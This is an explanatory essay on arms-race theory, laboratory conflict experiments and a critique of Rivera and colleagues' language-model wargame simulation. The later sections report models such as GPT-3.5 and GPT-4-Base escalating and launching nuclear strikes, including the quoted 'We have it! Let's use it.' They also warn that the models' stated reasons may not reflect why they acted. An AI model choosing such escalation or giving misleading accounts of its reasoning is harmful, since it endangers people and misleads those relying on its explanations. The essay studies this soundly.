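Political scientists have long disagreed about whether a world with two great powers is safer than one with several. Kenneth Waltz argued that it is, because each power knows whom to watch and neither relies on allies that could desert it or drag it into a war. With several powers, he argued, a government can misjudge who will side with whom. John Mearsheimer agreed, and added that more powers mean more pairs that could fight (one pair among two powers, 28 among eight) and more opportunities for the strong to gang up on the weak.

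Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer took the opposite view in 1964. They argued that a government facing several others can give each only part of its attention, so a quarrel between any two builds up more slowly. Rivals on one issue may also need each other on another. Deutsch and Singer thought arms races would slow as well, because each nation sees only part of any other power's buildup as directed at itself. In Richardson's terms, they assumed that a nation divides a fixed total reaction among its rivals.

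The dispute is mainly about war, and a world with two great powers could have fewer wars but more weapons. Waltz accepted that two great powers tend to overreact to each other, and that they keep the balance by building up their own forces instead of collecting allies. He considered overreaction the lesser evil because it mostly costs money. History provides little evidence to settle the question, since the Cold War is the main modern example of such a world, and nuclear weapons may explain why its two great powers never fought each other directly.

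### Arming as a contest

A choice between arming and holding back leaves out how much governments arm. Economists study that decision as a *contest*, in which rivals spend effort they cannot recover to improve their chances of winning a prize. In the version named after Gordon Tullock, a nation's chance of winning equals its share of all arms, so a nation with 30 of 40 units has a 75% chance. The same formula applies if the nations divide the prize in proportion to their arms, because a nation that cares only about its average return is indifferent between 75% of the prize and a 75% chance of winning all of it.

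Let a nation spend x, its rivals together spend Y, and the prize be worth V. The nation's expected gain is

Vx/(x + Y) − x

One more unit of arms increases the first term by VY/(x + Y)² and costs 1, so the nation should keep adding arms until the two are equal. If n identical nations all do this, Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. The condition becomes V(n − 1)x/(n²x²) = 1, which gives

x = (n − 1)V/n²

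For a prize of 100:

| Nations | Each spends | Total spending | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 75 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 10.9 | 87.5 | 1.6 |

Each nation spends less on arms when it has more rivals, because its chance of winning is smaller, but together the nations waste more of the prize. With eight nations, their total spending leaves only an eighth of the prize's value. Researchers running simulations should report both total spending and spending per nation, since the average alone would make eight nations look more restrained than two.

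Nations with little at stake should spend nothing on arms. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives a general solution that allows for different valuations and costs. If two nations each value the prize at 100 and arms cost everyone the same, a third nation should spend nothing unless it values the prize at more than 50. According to a theorem used in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026), this is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, so researchers don't have to choose among several predictions.

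The contest also makes arms races harder to detect. With two nations and a prize of 100, the best reply to a rival's spending of Y is 10√Y − Y. It is 21 if the rival spends 9, 25 if the rival spends 25, and 16 if the rival spends 64. If the rival spends 100 or more, the best reply is to spend nothing. The best reply therefore rises until the rival spends 25, which is the equilibrium, and then falls. Near that point it barely changes, so an experimenter who slightly changed one side's arms would see almost no response and might wrongly conclude that the other side was ignoring its rival. Testing large changes in both directions would make a response easier to detect.

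### Guns versus butter

The prize in that contest comes from outside. In a *guns-versus-butter model*, nations fight over what they produce themselves, and every unit that they spend on arms is a unit they cannot use for production. Garfinkel and Skaperdas work through the case of two nations that each have resources R. Each spends G on arms and uses the rest to produce butter, and arms determine who gets all the butter. The first nation's expected payoff is

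G₁/(G₁ + G₂) × (2R − G₁ − G₂)

An extra unit of arms raises a nation's chance of winning by G₂/(G₁ + G₂)², which is 1/(4G) if both nations spend the same amount G. The butter at stake is 2(R − G), so the expected gain is (R − G)/(2G). The nation gives up one unit of butter, which it would have enjoyed with probability one half, so the expected loss is 1/2. The gain equals the loss when G = R/2. Each nation therefore spends half of what it has on arms and ends up, on average, with half of what it could have had in peace.

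That result depends on how *decisive* arms are. Researchers usually represent this by raising each side's arms to a power m before calculating the shares. With 60 units against 40, the stronger side wins 55% of the time if m is 0.5, 60% if m is 1 and 69% if m is 2. The share of resources spent on arms is m/(m + 1), which is a third, a half and two thirds for these three values of m.

Adding nations makes each one arm less when the prize is fixed, but more when each new nation adds its own resources to the prize. In the second case, if m is 1, the same calculation for n nations gives G = (n − 1)R/n, so eight nations would each spend 87.5% of their resources on arms. Arming increases because there is more butter to capture and each nation bears a smaller share of the butter lost to its own arming.

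A richer nation can end up no more powerful than a poorer one. If two nations have resources of 120 and 80 and m is 1, both should spend 50 on arms, and each can expect half of the butter. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the *paradox of power*. A poorer nation gives up little by fighting, because the other side produces most of the butter it hopes to capture. Being better at production can even be a handicap. If the first nation produces four times as much from each unit of resources, its rival buys twice as many arms and wins two thirds of the time. Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that the split may not be equal under other assumptions about production, for instance if each side's output is more useful when combined with the other's.

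### When anarchy breaks down

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asks whether such a struggle can last when nations fight over the resources themselves, such as land, and not just over what they produce. More land then pays for more fighting, and more fighting wins more land. If two nations hold shares p₁ and p₂ of the land and devote fractions f₁ and f₂ of their resources to fighting, then

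p₁/p₂ = (f₁/f₂)^m × (p₁/p₂)^m

and therefore p₁/p₂ = (f₁/f₂)^(m/(1 − m)). The exponent grows without limit as m approaches 1, so a small extra effort brings a larger and larger gain in land.

Each of N identical nations balances this gain against lost production. If it increases its fighting effort by 1%, its land grows by about m(N − 1)/[(1 − m)N] percent, while its output per unit of land falls by about f/(1 − f) percent. These are equal when

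f = m(N − 1)/(N − m)

When m = 0.5, nations spend 33% of their resources on fighting if there are two of them and 47% if there are eight. When m = 0.9, the shares are 82% and 89%. As m approaches 1, the share approaches 100%, whatever the number of nations.

At that point anarchy is no longer stable. Suppose that two nations fight equally hard but one has twice as much land. If m is 0.5, the ratio of their land falls from 2 to 1.41 and then 1.19 over successive rounds of fighting, until they are equal again. If m is 1.5, the ratio grows to 2.8, 4.8 and 10.4, until one side has nearly everything. The dividing line is m = 1. Hirshleifer says anarchy also fails if incomes fall below what the contestants need to survive, which can happen when there are too many of them. With m = 0.5 and land worth 100 in total, two nations would each produce 33, but eight would each produce less than 7. When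 anarchy fails, it can give way to a hierarchy or to formless disorder.

These models make predictions that experimenters can test by changing one feature of a game at a time. The last column shows why they first need to know which game the players are in:

| Change | Prediction | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| More rivals | With a fixed prize, each arms less but the total rises | Each arms more if rivals fight over one another's output or land |
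| A known last round | In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone arms from the start | In an assurance game, restraint can last to the end |
| Costless messages | Less arming, if the sides are mainly unsure of each other's motives | No effect in a prisoner's dilemma |
| More decisive arms | A larger share of resources goes to arms | With contested land, no stable balance exists once m reaches 1 |

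## How do people behave in laboratory arms races and conflict games?

Since the 1960s, experimenters have tested predictions like these by paying people to play small conflict games. Very few games let weapons pile up from round to round, as they do in a real arms race. Most isolate one part of the problem, such as whether people will disarm first or how much they will spend to win a prize.

### Missiles and factories

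In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues describe a disarmament game that 64 pairs of male students played in the 1960s. Each player had 20 two-sided tokens. Half of the pairs used tokens with a missile on one side and a factory on the other, and the rest used plain poker chips. Players began fully armed and chose how many missiles to turn into factories. Each conversion cost the player one unit and gave the partner two. If both converted everything, each earned 20 units, worth four cents, and if neither converted anything, both earned nothing. A player who stayed fully armed against a fully disarmed partner earned 40 units, and the partner lost 20.

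This is a prisoner's dilemma with 21 choices instead of two, and the equilibrium of a single round is to convert nothing. As a group, the students armed less than this equilibrium predicts. By the last five of the 55 rounds, 26 pairs had almost completely disarmed, 17 were still almost fully armed, and 21 had settled on neither.

Calling the tokens missiles made almost no difference to these numbers. The pace of the game mattered more. Pairs that began with a slow version, in which they converted tokens over 20 small moves, disarmed more often, even though the payoffs were the same. Pilisuk and colleagues suspected that the slower pace gave players time to rethink the situation. They also acknowledged that players who start fully armed and get 20 chances to move may disarm partly out of boredom.

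Personality predicted little about how participants played. One participant who actively campaigned for disarmament repeatedly rearmed at his partner's expense. He explained afterwards that the opportunity to make a killing had been too great.

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a superpower could wind down the arms race by making small concessions on its own and inviting the other side to reciprocate. The missile game partly supported this idea. Pairs in which both players made a large concession in the same early round usually disarmed, but a concession that the partner did not soon return did not lead to disarmament. However, the players chose their own concessions, so the successful pairs may simply have contained more cooperative people.

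In *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, Pilisuk (1984) addressed this problem by having some people play against a programmed opponent. One program matched whatever the person had done, and another was conciliatory. Both were markedly effective at getting people to disarm. So conciliation can work, as Osgood thought, but so can plain reciprocity. The results were less encouraging when people played each other. Players could ask to inspect the other side's weapons, and some used the inspections to deceive. Others launched surprise attacks out of fear, even when an attack had virtually no chance of success.

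### Why do people overspend in contests?

Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory test of the contest model in 1989. Two people competed for $8, and the model predicted that each would spend $2, but on average they spent significantly more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 such studies and found significant overspending in 28 of them. The median excess was 72%, and the excess ranged from 10% to 256% in the studies with significant overspending. With two players and a prize of 100, an excess of 72% means each player spends 43 instead of 25 and can expect to gain 7 instead of 25.

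The excess grows with the number of rivals. An experiment by Lim and others, which Sheremeta cites, found overspending of 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. Applied to a prize of 100, these rates give the following amounts:

| Players | Equilibrium spending, each | People's spending, each | People's total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 65 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 30.2 | 121 |
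| 9 | 9.9 | 32.6 | 293 |

Theory predicts that each player will spend less when there are more rivals. People spent more than predicted and hardly adjusted to the number of rivals, so nine players together spent almost three times what the prize was worth.

One likely cause of overspending is error. A confused player who picks a number at random will spend more if the budget is larger, because there are more high numbers to pick. Sheremeta tested this with four players and a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium is 22.5 each. With a budget of 60, people spent 29.3 on average, and with a budget of 40 they spent 21.0. Random choices would average 30 and 20. So the same people could appear to spend more or slightly less than the equilibrium depending on their budget, which should have made no difference. Sheremeta cautions that a bigger budget also makes people richer, which might make them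 more willing to spend. The exact relationship between budget and overspending is also disputed. Chowdhury and Moffatt note that Sheremeta assumed it was linear, whereas another experiment found that overspending first rises and then falls as budgets grow.

Some people like winning for its own sake, so error cannot be the whole explanation. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40% of participants still paid to compete for it, and those who paid more also tended to spend more on real prizes. Some may have bid because they thought the experimenter expected it. In another study, two thirds of participants behaved as if they cared about earning more than their rivals.

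People also misjudge probabilities, but this explains less of the overspending. A standard model of such misjudgments predicts that two players competing for 100 will spend only 13 each, well below the equilibrium of 25, so it cannot explain overspending in two-player contests. Whatever the cause, players lose little by overspending. In a four-player contest for 100, a player who spends double the equilibrium amount while the others keep to it gives up less than 4 units of expected gain.

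Players overspend less when they divide the prize in proportion to their spending instead of competing for all of it. The equilibrium is the same in both cases, but dividing the prize may give people clearer feedback, and no single player wins.

People also differ widely around the average. In one four-player contest, the only equilibrium was for everyone to spend 15, but some participants consistently spent far more than others, and individuals changed their spending from round to round. People who dislike risk or losses spend less. In one of the studies, women spent 25% more than men, and people who said religion was very important in their daily lives spent 26% less than others. Average human spending is therefore a weak benchmark unless it is reported with the spread.

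### Fighting over what others produce

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the guns-versus-butter model in 24 experiments with 279 people. The results broadly matched the direction of the model's predictions, including the paradox of power. But playing the same partner repeatedly did little to produce peace.

Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, thought this might be because the game offered no fully peaceful outcome. In their version, each player divides a budget between production and fighting. If either player spends anything on fighting, a lottery picks a winner, with each player's chance proportional to their spending on fighting, and the winner decides how much of the loser's output to take. If neither does, both keep all their output. In equilibrium, each player spends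 half of the budget on fighting, whether they meet once or for a known number of rounds.

The 76 participants played ten rounds against changing opponents and ten against the same one. Against changing opponents, they began by spending 52% of their budgets, close to the equilibrium, but reached 71.5% by the tenth round. By then four fifths of them were spending more than half, which is not worthwhile whatever the other side spends. Winners took 98% of what the losers had produced.

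Spending climbed because people who had spent less than their opponent increased their spending in the next round, while people who had spent more did not reduce theirs. This is closer to Richardson's idea of a race than anything in the missile game, since it shows people arming in response to what others have done. But the reaction only pushed spending up, whereas the nations in Richardson's equations respond to a rival's cuts as well as its increases. Spending stayed level when the rules forced winners to take everything, and also when the players shared the output in proportion to their spending.

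When players faced the same opponent every round, they spent an average of only 38% of their budgets on fighting. This average is also misleading, because it falls between two very different groups. Of the 38 pairs, 25 never had a peaceful round and spent 54.5%. The other 13 had at least five peaceful rounds each and spent 6.5%. Five of these 13 began peacefully, and the other eight fought first and then made peace.

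In all eight of those cases, one player had just spent nothing on fighting and left everything exposed. If the other player then took relatively little, peace followed in the next round 44% of the time, compared with 6% if they took a lot. These figures come from only 33 observations, but they are consistent with the missile experiments, in which concessions worked when the other side returned them. Spending was therefore below the equilibrium in repeated play and above it among strangers.

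### Attacking out of fear

People in contests may fight because they want the prize, so several experimenters have removed it to see whether fear alone is enough to make people attack. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) let two people either attack each other or do nothing. An attacker loses something, the victim loses more, and neither side gains by attacking. Simunovic points out in *The Preemptive Strike Game* that doing nothing is the best choice for both. A significant proportion of participants attacked anyway, because the other person might attack them.

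*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 people and found that fear led to attacks but a desire to cause harm did not. Whether the opponent belonged to the participant's own group or another one made no difference, but the experimenters had created these groups arbitrarily, and real national hostility might well have an effect.

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) extended the problem over many rounds. Two players accumulate earnings, and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses everything earned so far, can earn very little afterwards, and can no longer strike back. Abbink and de Haan used four versions of the game to separate spite from the fear of it. They found no pure spite, but a strong fear that others were spiteful, which drove up to 80% of participants to strike in some conditions. In others,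 trust grew between the players and made them much less hostile. Players who care only about money would never strike, so people in these experiments struck far more often than predicted.

### An arms race with rockets

The closest laboratory equivalent of an arms race adds weapons to this game. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) paired 228 students in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, players earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket", which the instructions called a token, for AU$1. Rockets lasted for the whole game.

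Either player could pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the other player lost all previous lottery earnings and 90% of future ones. If the two had equal numbers, both had these losses. A striker with fewer rockets destroyed only their own earnings. Since strikes cost money and bring none, backward induction predicts no rockets and no strikes.

| Version | Average spending on rockets (out of AU$12) | Pairs with a strike |
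|---|---|---|
| Basic game | AU$7.22 | 45% |
| Rival's rockets hidden | AU$7.60 | 10% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | AU$2.43 | 70% |
| Half-rocket lead, plus trade | AU$3.27 | 27% |

People armed and struck more than predicted in all four versions. In the basic game, one player gained a lead in 17 of the 29 pairs, and the leader struck in 13 of those, usually at once. Hiding the rockets prevented most strikes, because a player who could not see the opponent's rockets risked attacking someone equal or stronger. A permanent imbalance made strikes more common. It also kept spending low, partly because early strikes ended the competition before either player had bought much.

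These players armed mainly because they feared what the other side might buy. Average spending was about the same when rivals' rockets were hidden, so much of the arming cannot have been a response to purchases that players could see. In the basic and hidden versions, 82% of buyers said they wanted insurance against a strike, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to attack.

Among pairs that never had a strike, spending was higher when rockets were visible (AU$10.38 against AU$7.96), so players may have been responding to what they saw. But a visible lead usually led to a strike, so the pairs that survived were mostly those that had stayed level. In 12 of the 16, both players bought a rocket every round, so their purchases don't show whether they were matching each other or would have bought a rocket anyway.

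In the version with trade, players could also bargain over AU$7 in each round, and they nearly always split it evenly. Far fewer players struck than in the same game without trade, since a strike would have ended the trade. Spending on rockets did not differ significantly between the two versions, so the figures do not support Abbink and colleagues' conclusion that trade also reduced arms races.

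Weapons can discourage fighting if they make it more destructive. In *The Costs of Conflict*, people first chose how heavily to arm and then whether to cooperate or fight, over repeated rounds. When the damage from fighting depended on how much they had armed, cooperation was nearly a third higher than when the damage was fixed. This matched the prediction and is the kind of effect Intriligator and Brito had in mind when they argued that an arms race could lead to peace.

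Prospects for growth also affect whether people fight. In *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025), a rising power and a declining one shared a sum of money over 21 rounds. Either could challenge the equal split, but a challenge destroyed part of the money and divided the rest according to strength. The sum grew, shrank or stayed constant across rounds, but the total available over the game was the same in all three conditions. So was the equilibrium, in which the stronger side challenged in the first eight and last eight rounds, when power was most unequal. But people fought most when the sum was shrinking and least when it was growing. Conflict fell significantly below the prediction only when the sum was growing. In the other two conditions, the rising power challenged more often than predicted.

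### Known endings and promises

Backward induction predicts too much conflict in one of these experiments and too little in another. In the game of Lacomba and colleagues, it predicts fighting in all ten rounds, but every peaceful pair spent nothing on fighting from the fourth round until the last, when some resumed fighting. In the rocket game, it predicts peace throughout, but people armed from the start.

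Doubt about the other player can explain both results. Jiang and colleagues cite an argument by Kreps and others that cooperation can survive in a prisoner's dilemma with a known ending. If there is some chance that the other side will reward cooperation, even a selfish player benefits from cooperating until near the end. In the rocket game, doubt has the opposite effect, because a small chance that the other side will strike makes a rocket seem worth having for protection. Late fighting is therefore normal among people, and if models turned hostile in the final rounds of a simulation, that alone would not show anything unusual about models.

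Sheremeta reports that when two contestants could talk, they usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In theory, non-binding promises should not change what people do in a single contest, because it has only one equilibrium. Seeing photographs of their rivals also led people to spend less. Some contestants avoided the contest by paying the other side or flipping a coin, sometimes even when the result was not binding. *Parity Promotes Peace* predicts that coin flips will settle disputes between near-equals but not between very unequal rivals, because a much stronger side has no reason to accept even odds, and its participants mostly behaved this way.

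But Zahedzadeh (2013) cites a 1967 experiment by Pilisuk and others in which being able to communicate did not necessarily increase cooperation, because players could use it to deceive each other. The effect of letting players communicate therefore depends on whether they can profit by lying.

### Are students a fair stand-in for governments?

One objection to these experiments is that the players are mostly students competing for small sums. Participants in the rocket game earned about AU$31.50 on average, so they had far less at stake than a country at war. In a survey of conflict experiments, Abbink accepts that the artificial setting may limit what they reveal about the outside world, but values the control it gives, since an experimenter can change one condition and hold the others constant.

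Abbink and colleagues consider whether leaders with expert advisers would reason their way to the peaceful equilibrium. They reply, citing the game theorist Robert Aumann, that even rational players may depart far from the equilibrium if they are slightly unsure that the other side is rational, or that the other side believes they are. Expert advice does not remove a government's doubts about the other side.

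Jiang and colleagues asked a representative sample of 813 Americans how likely tensions between the United States and China were to escalate into conflict. Respondents thought conflict was more likely if the world economy slowed, in line with the laboratory results. The survey shows that this pattern seems plausible to the public, but it is not evidence of how leaders would act.

Governments also decide in groups, and the evidence on how groups behave is mixed. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, cite earlier studies in which belonging to a group made people greedier, while Pilisuk and colleagues mention unpublished results in which teams of three cooperated more after talking among themselves. Laboratory levels of arming are thus a poor guide to what a cabinet would spend. The objection is weaker for comparing people with language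 models, because both can play the same game, though the results describe only those participants playing under those rules.

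## Do simulated nations arm in response to each other, or simply arm?

In the rocket game, nobody could tell whether players who bought a rocket in every round were matching each other or would have bought the rockets anyway. The simulation that Rivera and colleagues released in January 2024 has the same ambiguity. Its evidence for an arms race is a set of rising curves, which would rise whether the nations were reacting to each other or arming out of habit. Rivera and colleagues took the buildup as a sign of "arms-race dynamics", and later authors have repeated the phrase. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, for example, write of the "rapid emergence of arms race dynamics" even from neutral starting conditions.

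### Eight nations over 14 days

Rivera and colleagues tested five language models from 2023. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-Chat were trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without this training, was unlikely to behave like the models people use. In each game, one of the five models played all eight nations, and GPT-3.5 was always the referee model.

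The games had three openings. In the neutral one, nothing had happened before day 1. In the invasion scenario, a country called Orange had just attacked its neighbor Purple and bombarded more than twelve cities. In the cyberattack scenario, a technology company had accused hackers backed by Green's government of breaking into systems at Blue's military bases, and Green had denied the accusation. Each model played each opening ten times, for a total of 150 games.

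Military capacity, the simulation's score for the strength of a nation's forces, rose for every model in every scenario. The table shows how hostile the models were in the neutral games. The escalation scores are averages per nation per day, on the scale that gives 4 points for enlarging the army and 60 for a nuclear attack:

| Model | Score on day 1 | Score on day 14 | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Nuclear actions per game |
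|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.85 | 5.75 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.15 | 26.02 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 2.17 | 4.28 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.23 | 4.22 | 2.58% | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 10.80 | 26.50 | 5.65% | 7.08% | 20.4 |

GPT-3.5's final score was 2.56 times its first, a rise of 156% (Rivera and colleagues mistakenly give the ratio, 256%, as the increase). GPT-4's score more than doubled by day 8, to 10.80, then fell. Across all the models and scenarios, scores were higher on the last day than on the first, but most of these differences could be due to chance. Scores in individual games changed much less smoothly than the averages. In some games, the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and Rivera and colleagues found no reliable way to predict when.

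The nuclear percentages are small because each game contains hundreds of actions, but GPT-3.5's 0.21% still amounts to more than one nuclear strike per game. GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons about 20 times per game, and once justified an attack by saying that a lot of countries have them and "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them in any scenario.

A model's nations could arm steadily and still get a low escalation score. Claude 2.0 averaged 4.79 points over the neutral games, barely more than a nation would score by enlarging its army once a day and doing nothing else, yet its nations' forces grew too. The escalation scores therefore don't show which models' nations were in an arms race.

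### Arms cost almost nothing

The buildup is less surprising given that each enlargement of the army reduced a nation's economic output by only 0.1%. A nation that enlarged its army once a day for the whole game would lose 1.4% of its output, while a single trade agreement raised the output of both partners by 2%. Rivera and colleagues print part of a GPT-4 game in the cyberattack scenario. On day 3, Yellow enlarges its army and also benefits from a trade agreement with White, and its output rises from 20.00 to 20.38.

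The simulation has no rule equivalent to the fatigue term in Richardson's equations. The next unit costs the same 0.1% whether a nation has 6 units or 16, and existing forces need no upkeep. Any fatigue has to come from the language model's choices, such as a choice to stop adding units because the army is large enough. The main constraint on arming is the limit of three actions a day, since an agent that enlarges its army gives up another action.

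The agents never saw the table of effects, but they could have worked out from their daily briefings that arming reduced output. The briefing for day 3 of the printed game, for example, showed that Purple's military capacity had risen from 6 to 7 while its output had fallen from 37.600 to 37.562. The list of actions was less informative. It described enlarging the army as strengthening the nation's military capacities and mentioned no drawback, although the general instructions stated that some actions used up resources. It described disarming as improving the nation's reputation but weakening deterrence. An agent with no interest in its rivals could reasonably have concluded from this list that arming was good.

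In Richardson's equations, a nation with a grievance but no fatigue arms without limit even if it ignores its rivals. The theory would therefore predict the rise that Rivera and colleagues observed even without an arms race.

The military score is also an imperfect record of arming. It rises by 1 when a nation signs a defense agreement, so part of each curve may reflect diplomacy. The agents' instructions said that an alliance enhances its members' military capacity, but the hidden table gave alliances no military effect, so the curve would not show an agent's attempt to gain strength through them.

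The agents also got a partly inaccurate picture of each other. In the June 2024 conference version of their paper, Rivera and colleagues say that the referee model has little room to bias the game because every action has a fixed effect. That is true of the game's numbers, but the agents also read the referee's account of events. In the printed game, the referee wrote that an alliance had boosted Blue's military capacity, which no alliance could do under the game's rules. Agents that reacted to this account would have been responding to a partly imaginary buildup.

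### Taking away goals and history

The nations' conflicting aims could also explain why they armed, so Rivera and colleagues reran the neutral scenario with changed instructions, using GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0. One variation removed the nations' goals and another removed their history with each other. Others banned messages, hid the list of past actions, or told the agents that the game was only a simulation. Military capacity ended at a somewhat different level in some of these games, but in most it followed the same general trend.

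So neither the goals nor the history seems essential to the buildup. But the experiment removed them one at a time, so a nation without a goal could still read that its neighbor had a claim on its territory, and a nation without a history could still want to expand. Removing both would come closer to Richardson's case of two nations with no grievances. GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions without goals, so goals apparently mattered more for attacks than for arms.

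The variation that hid the list of past actions didn't change the overall trend. If agents armed mainly because they had read that a rival had just enlarged its army, hiding the list should have slowed them down. However, they could still see rivals' arms figures change and read the referee's account. No variation hid the arms themselves, whereas one version of the rocket game with human players did.

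### Why the curves can't settle the question

In an invented example, two nations start with 10 units of arms each and play 14 turns. If each adds 1 unit every turn out of habit, both end at 24. If each instead adds a tenth of whatever its rival holds, both end at about 38, because each purchase leads to a slightly larger one. But two nations that each add 2 units a turn out of habit also end at 38, so we can't conclude from the final total alone that the nations were racing.

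The difference shows up when the rival's arms no longer depend on what the nation does. The table follows a nation that adds 1 unit a turn by habit, one that adds a tenth of its rival's stock, and one that does half of each:

| Rival's arms | Habit only | Reaction only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero throughout | 24 | 10 | 17 |
| 10 throughout | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 throughout | 24 | 38 | 31 |
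| A copy of the same nation | 24 | 38 | 30 |

All three nations end at 24 when the rival's arms are fixed at 10. If the rival has disarmed completely, the habitual armer still reaches 24, but the purely reacting nation buys nothing. In Richardson's terms, the habitual armer has a grievance term of 1 and a reaction coefficient of zero, while the reacting nation has a reaction coefficient of 0.1 and no grievance. Comparing two rows gives the coefficient. Raising the rival's arms from zero to 10 makes the reacting nation buy 14 more units over 14 turns, or 1 more per turn, which is a tenth of the increase.

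The shape of the curve could, in principle, also help show whether nations are reacting to each other, since the purchases of two reacting nations grow from 1 unit on the first turn to about 3.5 on the last. But the rules of Rivera and colleagues' simulation make this growth hard to see. Each enlargement adds exactly 1 unit, and a nation has only three actions a day, so it can't respond to a much larger threat with a much larger purchase. A reaction would mostly appear as arming more often.

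In the first three days of the printed game, the nations seem to have armed more out of habit than in response to each other. On day 1, five of the eight enlarged their armies before any rival had bought anything. Four did so on day 2 and six on day 3, and none disarmed. Blue enlarged its army on all three days and finished day 3 with 16 units, while its rival Red had only 12. If Blue had only wanted to keep up with Red, it would have had no reason to buy more. But this is a small part of one game, and the arming on day 1 may have been a response to the alleged cyberattack or to the forces that rivals held at the start.

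Rivera and colleagues also found that a model generally chose a similar mix of actions whichever nation it was playing. This fits habit better than reaction to other nations, because the nations faced very different threats. Orange had openly expansionist aims and terrible relations with Purple, while Green was far from everyone and mostly avoided conflict. However, the comparison uses broad categories of action and doesn't isolate arming. The most violent actions did vary by nation, with Blue, Orange, Purple and Red tending to be more violent than Green, Pink and Yellow.

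Some of the reasons the models wrote for arming refer to rivals, and others don't. GPT-3.5, playing Red, wrote that it was "crucial to respond to Purple's nuclear capabilities" before it enlarged its army and launched a full nuclear attack. Claude 2.0, playing Purple, wrote, "To enhance Purple's capabilities, I will increase military capacities." Rivera and colleagues warn that such statements probably don't reveal why a model acted as it did. A model trained on books about strategy may write about deterrence while making a purchase it would have made anyway.

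The format of the agents' briefings may have encouraged them to react more to a rival's buildup than to its restraint. Each morning's briefing listed only the resources that had changed since the day before. If Pink bought nothing, its arms didn't appear, and the other agents could only tell that it had held back by noticing the omission. Rivera and colleagues chose this format partly because early tests suggested that it helped the agents react to changes.

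### How to measure the reaction

In the most direct test, a model would play Purple while a simple program played the other seven nations, sending the same messages and signing the same treaties in every game. The scripted nations would disarm by 1 unit a day in one set of games, hold their forces constant in another, and add 1 unit a day in a third. If Purple armed equally in all three, it would not be responding to its rivals' forces. If it armed less when they disarmed, the size of the difference would give its reaction coefficient. Purple might instead arm more when they disarmed, to expand at the expense of weaker neighbors. That would also be a reaction, but not the kind that drives Richardson's races.

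Disarming is a friendly act as well as a reduction in arms, so this experiment would not show whether Purple was responding to the friendliness or to the reduction. Some games should therefore start with rivals that have few arms and neither add to them nor reduce them. The briefing would also have to list every nation's arms each day, even when they hadn't changed.

Another version of the experiment would need no new games, though it would measure only the immediate response. To study escalation, Rivera and colleagues suggest pausing a game just before a critical decision and rerunning that decision many times. An experimenter could pause on day 7, change only the figure for Orange's arms, and ask the model for Purple's next move a hundred times at each figure. The figures should go well above and below the original one, since in a contest the best reply hardly changes near the equilibrium.

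The existing games could also provide an estimate, because Rivera and colleagues released their data. The 150 main games contain 15,600 cases in which a nation could respond to the previous day (8 nations on 13 days in each game). A regression would fit an equation such as

Δx = c + aR − mx

Here Δx is what a nation adds on a given day, R is what all its rivals together held the day before, and x is what it held itself. The constant c, which can differ between nations, represents habit, and the coefficients a and m are Richardson's reaction and fatigue. The one-day delay is needed because all the nations choose at the same time, and it is a step-by-step counterpart to the delay in Faria and Martynyuk's equations. Pacts and battles also change the military score, so Δx should count only decisions to enlarge or reduce the army.

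If every rival counts equally, this regression has trouble separating a nation's response to its rivals' arms from its response to its own. On any given day, the rivals' arms equal the total minus the nation's own, so the best-armed nation always faces the smallest rival stock. If it buys less than the others, this could be because its own army is a burden or because its rivals look weak, and we can't tell which from that day's figures. Comparing different days helps only if nothing else changed between them, but tensions rise, alliances form and the end of the game approaches.

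One remedy is to give more weight to the rivals a nation has reason to fear. Purple should care more about Orange than about distant Yellow, so two nations with equally large armies can face different threats on the same day. Another remedy is to compare the ten games that begin identically and check whether Purple armed more in those where Orange had armed more the day before. The randomness in the models' answers makes this a kind of natural experiment. But an invasion elsewhere could have alarmed both nations in the same game, so even a clear relationship would be weaker evidence than a test with scripted rivals.

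No published study appears to have measured how strongly simulated nations react to their rivals' arms. Without fatigue, the restraint that comes from the burden of existing arms, even a small reaction to each of seven rivals would eventually make the buildup accelerate. Until someone measures that reaction, the simulation shows that nations arm, but not that they arm in response to each other.

### Mobilizing for a war that never comes

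In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) had already used language models to simulate the outbreak of real wars. In their version of the First World War, eight agents play Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Serbia, the Ottoman Empire and the United States under disguised names. Each has a profile of its forces, economy, history and policies. They can form alliances, sign treaties, send messages, mobilize and declare war. When the trigger was the assassination of the Austrian archduke, a world war broke out in every game.

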